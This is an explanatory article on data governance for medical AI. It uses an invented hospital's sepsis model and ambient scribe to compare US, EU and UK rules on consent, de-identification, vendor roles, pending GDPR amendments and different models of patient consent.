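# Data governance for AI in health care: consent, data quality and security of patient information

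## What patient data does medical AI use, and what must a policy govern?

Data governance in health care is the control of who may use patient information, for what purpose and under what safeguards. Hospitals practised it long before artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to keep records confidential and to decide which researchers could see them. AI has widened what it must cover, because a hospital can now use years of old records to build a program that predicts who will fall ill, or let a company's software listen to consultations and draft the notes. An organisation sets out its rules for all of this in a data-governance policy, which also names the people who are responsible for them.

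Medical AI uses data produced during care, including vital signs, blood results, prescriptions, diagnosis codes, scans, letters and bills. *A rapid review on the application of common data models in healthcare* (von Gerich, Chomutare and colleagues, 2025) examined 69 studies that converted health records into a shared format. Of these, 51 included medication data, 49 included diagnoses and 40 included patient demographics. The review covered only textual records, so it leaves out the images that radiology software uses and the recorded speech that hospitals have recently begun to collect.

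### One hospital, two systems

Northmere is an invented hospital with 400 beds and ten years of electronic records, covering about 200,000 admissions. Its data would take much the same path in Ohio, Lyon or Leeds, but under different laws.

Northmere is running two AI projects. Its own analysts are building a sepsis-warning model that scores each inpatient every hour for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat best when they catch it early. The hospital is also buying an ambient scribe from a vendor. This software records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign.

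A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. In its plainest form, the sepsis model could be

score = w₁ × temperature + w₂ × heart rate + w₃ × blood lactate + … + b

where w₁, w₂, w₃ and b are the model weights. Training is the procedure that sets them. A computer takes the readings of a past patient, compares the resulting score with what actually happened to that patient, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have shrunk the error, and repeats this across the whole collection, usually many times. Afterwards the hospital could delete every record and still have a working model, because the weights are all it needs. The language model inside the scribe rests on the same principle, with billions of weights.

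Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised collection, such as Northmere's cardiology letters, and it changes the model's weights. A prompt is the input that a person or program gives a finished model when using it. The scribe's prompt includes the transcript of the consultation. Prompting does not change the weights, so a patient's words do not become part of the scribe unless the vendor keeps the prompt and trains on it later.

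### The path of the data

Data collection happens during ordinary care. A nurse enters a temperature, the laboratory returns a lactate result, and a doctor types a line about how the patient looks. If staff take observations late or skip them, the gaps will make a patient look healthier in the data than they are. An AI scribe, by contrast, collects too much. Its microphone picks up a daughter's remark about her own miscarriage and a patient's aside about his employer, which no clinician would have written down.

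To build the sepsis model, Northmere's analysts copy records from the care system into a research store. In this procedure, called "extract, transform, load", they pull the source data, convert them to a standard format and write them into the store. The copying begins a secondary use, meaning a use of patient data for something other than that patient's care. It also creates new risks. A script that turns "not measured" into zero can corrupt thousands of rows without anyone noticing. If a patient later has a mistaken diagnosis removed from the record, the research copy may keep it. Analysts who never treated these patients can also now read their records.

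The next step is to label every past admission with whether the patient had sepsis and when it began, since the model learns to predict these labels. Northmere could take them from billing codes or have doctors reread the charts, which is slower and exposes more private information to more people. If the team instead uses the hour at which a doctor ordered antibiotics, the model will learn to spot patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, and patients whose sepsis the ward missed will be labelled as not having it.

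Training carries two further risks for patients. One is memorisation, where the model retains details of particular training records. This matters most for people with rare conditions. The other is bias, as Von Gerich and colleagues warn that training on data from a single source can produce skewed results that harm the most vulnerable groups. Training only on Northmere's data would carry this risk.

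Local validation means testing a tool on an organisation's own patients before relying on it. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), gives the example of a tool developed mainly on younger, healthy patients that performs worse on older ones. Home-built models need local validation too. Northmere should test its own on admissions that the analysts kept out of training, preferably recent ones, and should test the scribe on the accents and languages of its own clinics.

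In live use, a missed alarm delays treatment, while too many false alarms lead nurses to ignore the screen. The scribe's errors are harder to notice. If the draft omits the "no" from "no chest pain" and a tired doctor signs it, the next clinician will read that the patient had chest pain. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and only periodic checks for documentation tools. Periodic checks seem too infrequent for scribes, since later clinical decisions rely on the notes. Drafts and scores also enter the record as new patient data, and some will be used to train the next model.

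Both systems keep logs, which between them hold audio, transcripts, prompts, drafts, the doctor's corrections and hourly scores. These logs can amount to a second medical record with weaker controls, and patients may have no right to see it. *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (American Medical Association, 2026) covers one of the first US rulings on this right, in which a Washington judge held that exam-room audio serves administrative purposes and is similar to handwritten notes. One ruling doesn't settle the question, but a Northmere patient who wants to prove that the scribe misheard her might be unable to get the best evidence.

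The last step takes data outside the hospital. The sepsis model can stay in the building unless Northmere sells or shares it. The scribe typically sends recordings to the vendor's servers, and the doctors' corrections are especially useful to a vendor improving its product. Stokes and Houser (2026), in *AI Governance in Health Information Practice*, note that some AI vendors retain data to refine their algorithms or train future models. The discussion of vendors covers what the law and the contract allow them to keep.

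### Identifiable data, and who decides on them

Data are identifiable when someone could work out whom they describe, even without a name. The European Commission's *Application of the GDPR* counts separate pieces of information as personal data if together they can identify one person. A row in Northmere's research store with an age, a postcode, a rare diagnosis and an admission date may be enough to identify a patient. Replacing the name with a code pseudonymises the data, but someone holding the key can reverse this, and EU law still treats the data as personal.

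This is especially complicated for a sepsis project, because many of the most informative records belong to patients who died. The EU's general data protection law does not cover the dead, though national law or professional confidentiality may. The US health privacy law protects their records for fifty years after death. Northmere's policy would ideally cover these records everywhere.

Privacy law also distinguishes the organisation that decides why and how data are processed from the one that processes them on its behalf. In Europe these are called the controller and the processor, and the processor acts on the controller's documented instructions. Northmere is the controller for both projects, and the scribe vendor is its processor while it transcribes and drafts. The European Commission gives the example of a builder's subcontractor who receives clients' contact details for a job and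 then sends those clients marketing. The subcontractor becomes a controller as well because it uses the data for its own ends. Likewise, a scribe vendor that trains its own products on Northmere's recordings, for its own purposes, becomes a controller and needs its own legal grounds.

The closest US term to "processor" is "business associate", a contractor that handles protected health information for an organisation bound by the US law. Protected health information is identifiable health information that such an organisation or its contractor holds in paper, electronic or spoken form.

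### The two laws in brief

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main US health privacy law. The US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, issued its Privacy Rule in December 2000 and amended it in 2002. The rule applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that convert billing data, and care providers that send standard transactions such as insurance claims electronically. These "covered entities" must sign a written contract with each business associate, which is also directly liable under some of the rules. Hospitals may use protected health information for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient; most other uses need the patient's written authorisation or must fit a listed exception. The rule does not restrict data that have been de-identified to its standard. According to HHS, an entity that is neither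 a covered entity nor a business associate does not have to comply. If a patient records her own appointment on a phone app she chose, HIPAA will usually not apply to the app's maker. State law may apply, because some states, including California, Washington and Nevada, have gone further than HIPAA.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to personal data since May 2018. It binds organisations established in the EU, wherever they process the data, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Health data are a specially protected category. A developer who trains on them needs a lawful basis under Article 6 and must meet a separate condition under Article 9, as *Health data governance and standards* from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains. Anonymous data, which nobody can reasonably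 link to a person, fall outside the law. The UK kept its own version when it left the EU, and that version's *General provisions* define health data broadly enough to include the provision of care, so the record of an appointment at an oncology clinic can count on its own. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed their negotiating position on a package that would amend the GDPR. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. The current text applies until the EU's institutions agree on a new one.

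HIPAA applies to certain organisations, whereas the GDPR applies to the data itself. The same recording can therefore have strong legal protection in Lyon but little in Ohio if HIPAA does not cover the organisation holding it.

### The parts of a policy and who owns them

There is no standard template for a data governance policy. Von Gerich and colleagues sort data governance into privacy and security, data management and linkage, access, and the use of data as evidence. Joint Commission and CHAI list seven elements of responsible AI use, among them ongoing quality monitoring, blinded reporting of safety events, and staff training. Neither list has a separate heading for provenance, the record of where data came from, on what terms, and what was done to them, though a hospital without that record cannot check much of the rest. The division below covers both of Northmere's projects. The owners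 listed are the usual ones, and in small hospitals one person will fill several of these roles.

| Part | What it settles at Northmere | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Which uses of records the hospital allows, and who can approve a new one | AI committee, with the privacy officer |
| Consent | When patients get a notice, a chance to object, or a request for permission | Privacy officer; research ethics board for research |
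| Anonymisation | How far analysts strip records before copying them, and who tests the result | Privacy officer, with the data team |
| Quality | Whether labels and readings are sound, and how local validation works | Clinical leads |
| Provenance | The source, terms and alterations of each dataset | Manager of the research store |
| Security | Who can open the store, the recordings and the logs | Security officer |
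| Vendors | What the scribe company may keep, reuse or pass on | Legal and purchasing staff, with the privacy officer |
| Oversight | Who approves, watches and switches off each system | AI committee, reporting to the hospital's board |

HIPAA requires covered entities to name a privacy official and a security official. Under the GDPR, public authorities and organisations whose main business involves sensitive data on a large scale must appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises and monitors, while the hospital, as controller, makes the decision. A research ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) reviews studies on people before they start. Clinical leads are the senior doctors and nurses of the service that will use the tool. For the AI committee, the Joint Commission and CHAI suggest executives, compliance and IT staff, clinicians, and people who can speak for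 patients. Some hospitals also have a chief health AI officer. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* describes this role as vetting new models, monitoring those in use and retiring those that perform poorly.

Having a governance structure does not guarantee that a project gets the right review. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes how one hospital added generative AI to its records system. Medical leadership, lawyers, cybersecurity staff and frontline clinicians all helped design the governance, and the ethics committee classified the project as a practice study, which allowed live deployment without a formal trial protocol. That may have been right for an optional tool, but because classification can determine whether a trial protocol is required, Northmere's policy should state who decides whether the sepsis model counts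 as research or as service improvement.

A policy must define responsibility for harm just as precisely. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, distinguishes between legal liability, the treating clinician's duty, the institution's governance and the vendor's obligations, and finds all four under-specified in the studies it covers. In one of those studies, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, but nobody had settled who was responsible for 12 missed cases. Outside certification helps only partly. The Joint Commission's new voluntary certificate covers a hospital's governance and data management but does not validate any AI product, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

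### Why rules for records fit AI badly

Most hospital privacy rules were developed for record systems and cover who may open a file, who may receive a copy, and what to do after a breach. Stokes and Houser argue that compliance programmes built for such systems miss the data flows that AI adds, including prompts, model retraining, vendor retention and outputs that contain patient information. For example, an employee who pastes a discharge summary into a public chatbot has disclosed it, possibly without leaving any trace in the hospital's audit logs.

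These gaps look fixable with existing tools. Northmere can extend its access rules to recordings and transcripts, write retention limits into the scribe contract, and train staff. Stokes and Houser recommend roughly this in their framework, which adds AI to a hospital's existing compliance programme, but they report no trial of it.

The sepsis model poses a harder problem. A hospital that shares a dataset can set an end date and demand deletion, but deleting the records does not change the weights of a model already trained on them. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, and WIPO concludes that developers must design systems able to honour such requests even when that is technically complex. For a research store, this means removing some rows. A finished model may have to be retrained without those records, and it is far from clear how often the law would require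 that.

*Data Access and Governance* (2026), an online handbook for academic medical centres, describes a 2025 notice in which the US National Institutes of Health classed AI models trained on controlled-access genomic data as derivatives of those data, subject to the same access restrictions. No such rule applies to most hospital records.

The later uses of a model are also open-ended, whereas a conventional research application names a question, a dataset and a closing date. Northmere could fine-tune its sepsis model to forecast intensive-care demand, license it to a chain of clinics, or give an insurer a version that ranks patients by expected cost. The scribe's recordings could train software that detects signs of depression in a voice. Nobody could have listed these uses for the patient when the hospital collected her data, and whether it must go back and ask her depends partly on the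 legal grounds for training. Northmere can at least avoid adopting such uses without a deliberate decision. Its policy can govern the model's weights in their own right, with a register entry that lists the records they came from, the uses the committee has approved, and the person who must sign before anyone adds another.

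## When may health records be used to train AI without asking the patient?

Northmere could lawfully train its sepsis model in Ohio, Lyon or Leeds without asking each patient, as long as the model serves the hospital's own care or research approved by the right body. The legal justification weakens as the model is extended to other hospitals and paying customers. It also depends on how easily people can be identified from the training records and who outside the hospital receives them. The three countries' laws treat these points differently, so the same project can need a review board's approval in one country and a notice to patients in another.

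### United States

Northmere's lawyers in Ohio could take the HIPAA Privacy Rule's provisions in the order below. The ban on sale applies whichever route they choose.

| Question about the project | Route | Section of 45 CFR | Patient's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it treatment, or part of running this hospital? | Treatment and health care operations | 164.501, 164.506 | Not needed |
| Is it research, and can the hospital ask the patients? | Authorisation | 164.508 | Needed |
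| Is it research that would be impracticable if the hospital had to ask? | Waiver by a review board | 164.512(i) | Not needed |
| Can the analysts work without names and other direct identifiers? | Limited data set | 164.514(e) | Not needed |
| Can they work with data that meet the de-identification standard? | De-identified data | 164.502(d), 164.514(a)–(b) | Not needed |
| Does anyone pay for protected health information? | Ban on sale | 164.502(a)(5)(ii) | Needed, with narrow exceptions |

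Running the finished model on a patient is treatment, but training it fits better under health care operations. Section 164.501 defines these as listed activities related to the hospital's work as a care provider, including quality improvement, evaluation of outcomes and protocol development, provided that generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. The same section defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Training the same model on the same records could therefore count as operations or research, depending on why the hospital started the project.

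If Northmere trains a model to reduce sepsis deaths on its own wards, HIPAA treats the work as health care operations and requires neither patients' signatures nor review board approval. Section 164.502(b) still limits the analysts to the minimum information necessary, so they would struggle to justify copying every psychiatric letter for a model that uses temperature and lactate.

A year later the team wants to publish. According to the HHS office that oversees research on people, an intention to publish does not by itself turn a quality project into research. But if the analysts redesign the work to show that their method predicts sepsis in hospitals generally, its main purpose has changed, and Northmere needs a research route from then on. Nobody outside the team is likely to notice the change, so the AI committee should write down the purpose at the start and review it whenever the team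 proposes a paper, a partner or a new set of records.

Then a software company offers to sell the model to other hospitals. Operations must relate to the functions that make Northmere a care provider, and it is hard to count building software for sale as one of them. HHS has not said exactly where the limit is. Northmere could argue that a licence only shares a tool it had already built for its own patients. That argument is reasonable if the model was finished before the deal, but weak if the company wants Northmere to retrain the model on more records to suit its customers.

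Under section 164.506(c)(4), one hospital may disclose identifiable records for another's quality work only if both have, or had, a relationship with the patient. So five unconnected hospitals that want to pool records for a joint sepsis model will usually need one of the other routes.

An authorisation is a document, signed by the patient, that describes the information, its recipients and the purpose. Since 2013, HHS has allowed authorisations to cover future research if the description is clear enough for the patient to expect that use. Collecting signatures for 200,000 past admissions would be slow, and many of those patients have moved or died, so retrospective projects tend to rely on a waiver instead. An institutional review board or privacy board can grant one if the use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and the research could not practicably be done without both the waiver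 and the identifiable information. To show minimal risk, Northmere needs a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them at the earliest opportunity, and a written assurance that it will not reuse the records elsewhere. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the hospital's hope of adapting the model for years.

A limited data set leaves out names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but may keep dates, towns, ZIP codes and ages. The dates make it useful for sepsis work, where timing matters. Northmere may share such a set for research, public health or health care operations once the recipient has signed a data use agreement, which among other things forbids identifying or contacting the patients. A limited data set is still protected health information, but de-identified data are not, so Northmere may even sell them without breaching HIPAA. De-identifying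 records counts as a health care operation, so the hospital does not need patients' permission to do it. The discussion of anonymity covers how an organisation shows that records meet the de-identification standard.

Northmere may not receive remuneration for protected health information without an authorisation that mentions the payment. HHS interprets remuneration to include benefits in kind, such as free software. The exception for research allows only a fee that covers the cost of preparing and sending the data. It is unclear whether selling a trained model could amount to selling the records it was trained on. If the weights retain nothing that identifies a patient, the argument that they are protected health information seems weak.

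*Dinerstein v. Google* came close to testing several of these rules. In 2017 the University of Chicago Medical Center gave Google several years of adult patients' records to train models that predict events such as readmission. The records had no names but kept dates of service and free-text notes. The agreement barred Google from identifying anyone and gave the university a perpetual licence to use the resulting models in its own non-commercial research. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued Google and the university in 2019. He argued that Google could match the dates to the location data it held on phone users, and that the licence was payment for the records.

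HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein relied mainly on contract and privacy claims under Illinois law. The trial judge accepted that the licence might count as remuneration but dismissed the case in 2020, in part because Dinerstein had shown no financial loss. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, ruling that he lacked standing because he did not allege that Google had identified him or was about to. The courts never decided whether the exchange was an unlawful sale, or where research ends and product development begins. A hospital that copies the Chicago arrangement may face less risk from private lawsuits, but HHS could still investigate it.

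### European Union

In Lyon, Northmere's legal ground under the GDPR depends on who runs it. A public hospital would normally rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers public-interest tasks set out in national or EU law. A private clinic could instead rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), if patients' interests do not outweigh the clinic's. Public authorities cannot use that ground for their official tasks.

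Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 9(2)(h) covers medical care and the management of health services, under a duty of professional secrecy, and a hospital improving its own sepsis care can plausibly rely on it. Article 9(2)(i) covers public health, including the quality and safety of care and medical devices, and Article 9(2)(j) covers scientific research. The exceptions for public health and research need a basis in EU or national law, and Article 9(4) lets countries add conditions for health data. French law requires a research project on health records either to follow a reference methodology from the CNIL, the data protection authority, or to get the CNIL's authorisation. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets a hospital reuse records it already holds for quality assurance, research and statistics, but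 tightly restricts passing them on. A hospital group with sites in Lyon and Cologne must therefore follow different national rules on training at each site, as well as the GDPR.

Northmere must also comply with purpose limitation under Article 5(1)(b). It collected the records for care and may not process them in a way incompatible with that purpose. For quality improvement, it applies the test in Article 6(4), which is based on factors including the link between the old and new purposes, the patients' expectations, the sensitivity of the data and the safeguards. Research is easier to justify because the GDPR treats it as compatible if the hospital meets Article 89. That article requires safeguards such as pseudonymisation, and the use of anonymous data wherever it would serve the research equally well. It also allows national law to limit patients' rights of access and objection where those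 rights would seriously impair the research.

The hospital must still tell patients about the new use. Article 13(3) requires an organisation that collected data directly from people to inform them before using the data for a new purpose. The exemption for disproportionate effort, in Article 14, applies only to data obtained from another source. A university that receives Northmere's old records may therefore be able to post a public notice instead of informing each patient, but Northmere has no such exemption for data it collected from the patients.

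### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, deals mainly with people and organisations outside the hospital that want to use its records. The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, and most of its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for some categories, including genomic and clinical-trial data, apply from 26 March 2031.

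From 2029, a company that wants Northmere's sepsis records can apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up. The purposes permitted by Article 53 include research that trains, tests or evaluates algorithms, including AI systems. Article 54 forbids using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums. This would bar an insurer from using the records to build the cost-ranking version of Northmere's model and setting premiums with it.

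The applicant must explain its purpose and, if it asks for pseudonymised records, why anonymised data would not be enough. The access body normally has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. Northmere, as the data holder, must then supply the data, normally within three months of the body's request. The applicant works on the data in a secure processing environment, the regulation's term for a secure data environment, and may take out only non-personal data.

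In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A company with a valid permit might therefore finish training a model and then be unable to remove its weights from the training environment until it has shown that they do not identify anyone.

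Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision. Under Article 71, an opt-out does not remove data from projects whose permits were issued earlier, and member states may let public bodies override it for certain public-interest purposes. Northmere will not need a permit for records it already holds, since the GDPR and national law continue to govern that use. Northmere may therefore still train its own model on the record of a patient who has opted out of the European system, unless national law or hospital policy gives her a further right to refuse.

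### Article 88bis and the Digital Omnibus

EU governments now want to write AI training into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two additions, which ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes: an Article 88c confirming that developers may rely on legitimate interests, and an exception in Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in training sets. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly rejected Article 88c. On 21 October, however, governments accepted a version of it, now called Article 88bis, in document ST-14756-2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

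Under Article 88bis an organisation could process personal data without consent to develop or operate an AI system, on the basis of legitimate interests. It would still have to weigh those interests against the individual's (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). This is a legal ground under Article 6 only. For health data, Cornelißen describes a much narrower exception. A training set may contain such data incidentally, but the developer may not collect them on purpose. A developer that finds them must delete them or, if this is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

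An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, explains the limit more fully. The exception does not apply where the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose. The developer must then use the existing exceptions in Article 9. It also does not cover sensitive data that people provide directly to an AI system in use. If the October text keeps these limits, and Cornelißen's account suggests that it keeps at least the first, Article 88bis would do almost nothing for either Northmere project. The sepsis model exists to process health data, and patients describe their symptoms directly to the scribe. The exception would help a company training a general language model on web pages if its filters had missed a few posts from a patient forum.

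Other parts of the package could matter more to hospitals. The June draft would let a hospital tell patients about new research through a public notice if contacting them individually took disproportionate effort, which would close the gap in Article 13. It would also confirm that research can be a legitimate interest and may serve commercial ends. The October version includes a principle-based definition of scientific research and targeted exemptions for it, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Cornelißen also describes a new Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify anyone from them. A company holding coded sepsis records without the key might then need no exception under Article 9. Contractors processing data on the hospital's behalf would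 still be covered by the GDPR.

The Council's stated reasons are mostly economic. White reports that Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister speaking for the Council presidency, promised that the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". His colleague Helen McEntee said that they would make it easier to operate across Europe while keeping high standards of privacy. The June draft justifies the sensitive-data exception on the grounds that developers cannot always find and remove stray health data, so a strict ban on such data could disproportionately hinder AI development.

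The Vienna privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, even for people who were never their customers and for data decades old. It says the text's safeguards, a right to object and a duty to take protective measures, only repeat existing law. This is largely right, though Cornelißen reads the text as letting people object to AI processing on any legal basis, whereas today the right mainly covers processing based on public tasks or legitimate interests. noyb's claim that companies could use all the personal data they hold with virtually no limits fits social media posts better than hospital records, because health data has a separate limit.

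In their joint opinion of February 2026, data protection authorities saw no need for the legitimate-interest article but supported harmonising the definition of research, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They also wanted the exception for incidental sensitive data to be clearer. By contrast, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both of the Commission's AI provisions.

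None of this is law, so Article 88bis is not yet a legal ground that a policy can cite. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that to happen in February 2027, which would miss the end-of-2026 target that EU leaders set for the package in March. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and a joint draft report by two of its committees largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl adds that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. In *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, Kitson (2026) still described the AI rule as a proposal on 26 November and reported that 64% of 114 senior compliance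 professionals in Irish finance opposed it.

### United Kingdom

In Leeds, Northmere must satisfy two bodies of law that developed separately. Under the UK GDPR, a public hospital can usually rely on its public task, together with the exception for either health care or research. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the research exception easier to claim by adding a statutory definition of scientific research that includes commercial work.

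The common-law duty of confidentiality is older and in some ways stricter. A clinician who learns something in confidence may not pass it on without a justification, and a lawful ground under the UK GDPR does not supply one. For a patient's own care, the law treats consent as implied: she expects the ward nurse to read the surgeon's note. She does not necessarily expect an analyst to read it in order to train software. Northmere can go through the possible justifications in this order:

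1. If the analysts receive only data that identify nobody, the duty does not stop them. In *Source Informatics*, decided in 1999, the Court of Appeal held that pharmacists did not breach confidence by passing on anonymised prescription data.
2. If the project needs confidential information, the hospital can ask patients for explicit consent.
3. If asking is impracticable, it can apply for support under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which sets the duty aside for medical purposes in England and Wales. An independent panel, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, advises on each application. The Health Research Authority decides on research, and the health secretary decides on other uses.
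4. Without any of these, only a legal requirement or an overriding public interest will do, and neither is a comfortable basis for building a sepsis model.

If the doctors who reread old charts to label them for the sepsis project never treated those patients, they are reading confidential information for a purpose other than care. Northmere would then need consent or section 251 support for the labelling, even if the analysts who train the model see only coded rows. In England the national data opt-out also applies to section 251 projects, so the hospital must remove patients who have opted out. The opt-out does not apply to anonymised data or to studies for which the patient has given explicit consent. Data protection law still applies to projects with section 251 support, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements.

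In the best-known British case, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients from 2015. DeepMind used them to test Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. The trust relied on implied consent because it considered the transfer direct care. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information in England, disagreed because the purpose of the transfer was to test the app. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998 by not telling patients enough and by sharing more records than the testing justified.

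The regulator imposed no fine and let the trust keep using Streams, on condition that it signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis and commission an audit. It acted against the trust, as controller, and made no finding against DeepMind. It did not need to rule on training, because Streams used a fixed NHS formula and was not trained on the records. A later claim for damages on behalf of the patients, *Prismall v Google*, failed. The Court of Appeal decided in December 2024 that the claim could not proceed for the whole group, because not every member had a realistic claim for misuse of private information. Individuals could still sue, though few would do so for what is likely to be a small sum.

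Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight, a model built to predict patients' future health events, on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. The training took place inside NHS England's secure data environment, and the records never left it. GPs had supplied some of the records for research on COVID-19. In 2025 a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted it about using the records this way, and questioned whether the project counted as pandemic research. NHS England paused the project.

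The pause did not settle whether, in law, a model that can forecast many kinds of illness counts as COVID-19 research because it is first used to study COVID-19, or whether weights trained on a whole country's records can count as anonymous. NHS England treated the data as de-identified, so the national opt-out did not keep anyone's record out of the training. The doctors who had supplied the records objected to the purpose of the training rather than to its security. Northmere's policy could guard against the same dispute by requiring the committee to ask the supplier before a model is trained for a use that the original terms of collection do not clearly cover.

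## What kinds of consent are possible, and what do patients want?

Northmere could ask a patient separately whether it may use software in her care, such as letting the scribe listen to today's consultation, and whether anyone may later train a model on her record. She may be glad that the scribe lets her doctor look at her instead of the keyboard, yet not want the vendor to train on her voice. A form with one signature for both doesn't let her accept one and refuse the other. The law often lets a hospital train models on patient records without permission, so whether and how to ask is largely the hospital's policy choice.

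### How each model runs

Specific consent covers one named project. Northmere's staff would explain the sepsis model to each patient, list the data it uses and the people who will see them, and collect a signature. The patient knows what she has agreed to, but if Northmere later wanted the model to forecast intensive-care demand, it would have to ask everyone who signed for new consent.

Broad consent covers a category of future work, and a committee approves each project on the patients' behalf. UK Biobank, a research database on half a million volunteers, works this way. Its participants joined between 2006 and 2010 and agreed to health-related research in general, years before training AI on medical images became routine.

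With dynamic consent, a patient uses an app or portal to see which projects would use her data and can change her permissions at any time. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, Italy, has used this model since 2011 with more than 13,000 adults. Analysts must check the current settings every time they copy records. Tiered consent is simpler and offers fixed levels, such as "universities but not companies". *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* (Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous, 2026) also describes meta consent, under which people choose how they want to be asked in future. All of these depend on patients continuing to open messages, so Northmere would have to decide in advance whether to treat no reply as consent or refusal.

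An opt-out model includes every patient who does not object. Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues (2025), in *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, describe one for a project that aims to predict strokes from the records of 118,736 people in Devon and Cornwall. A member of the care team links the coded records, removes everyone on the national opt-out register, then strips the remaining identifiers and passes the data to the researchers. After the identifiers are gone, nobody can find the record of a person who objects. People also have to know that they can object. The team had publicised the project mainly on wards and social media, and added posters in supermarkets, surgeries and post offices after participants pointed out who would miss it.

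With notice only, patients are told but have no choice. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a proposal by Mello and colleagues in JAMA that bases the duty to notify patients about AI in their care on how serious the physical risk is and whether patients can do anything in response. Training on old records puts nobody at physical risk, and notice alone leaves patients little to do, so the same test would make notice of training almost optional. That seems too lenient, because a public list of planned projects lets people complain in time. The GPs who objected to Foresight might have done so before the training if they had seen one.

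In a collective model, a group decides together, because data about one member can reveal something about the rest. In the 1990s researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who understood that it was for research on diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the dispute and returned the samples.

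First Nations in Canada set out the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession in 1998 to govern their data. Under them, a First Nation collectively owns information about its people, controls how others collect and use it, can see it no matter who holds it, and preferably keeps it in its own physical custody. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A hospital that followed either set would negotiate with the community's governing body before training any model on its data. The agreement would also have to cover the model's weights, because custody of the records gives a community little control if a company holds a model trained on them.

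A data trust extends the idea to people who have no government of their own. Trustees with a legal duty to the patients hold the rights over the data, judge applications to use it, and can set conditions or charge companies. It is much harder to decide who may speak for a group such as everyone treated for sepsis in Leeds, and a patient whose trustees overrule her still has not agreed. Larrauri and colleagues propose a lighter arrangement in which patient organisations hold seats on governance boards and audit panels.

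### Can anyone consent to uses that nobody can describe?

Consent is informed only if people know what they are agreeing to. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) argues that AI breaks this condition, because developers keep finding new applications. Someone who agrees to diabetes research may contribute to a commercial product for an unrelated disease. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) describes an algorithm from Google and its sister company Verily that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Eye doctors cannot do this, so no consent form could have mentioned it. Some of the photographs came from UK Biobank, whose volunteers had given broad consent.

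Refusing consent also protects patients less than they might expect. Larrauri and colleagues point out that companies can draw inferences about whole groups, even from data that don't identify anyone. If enough people with bipolar disorder let a company train software on their speech, the software may detect the disorder in someone who refused.

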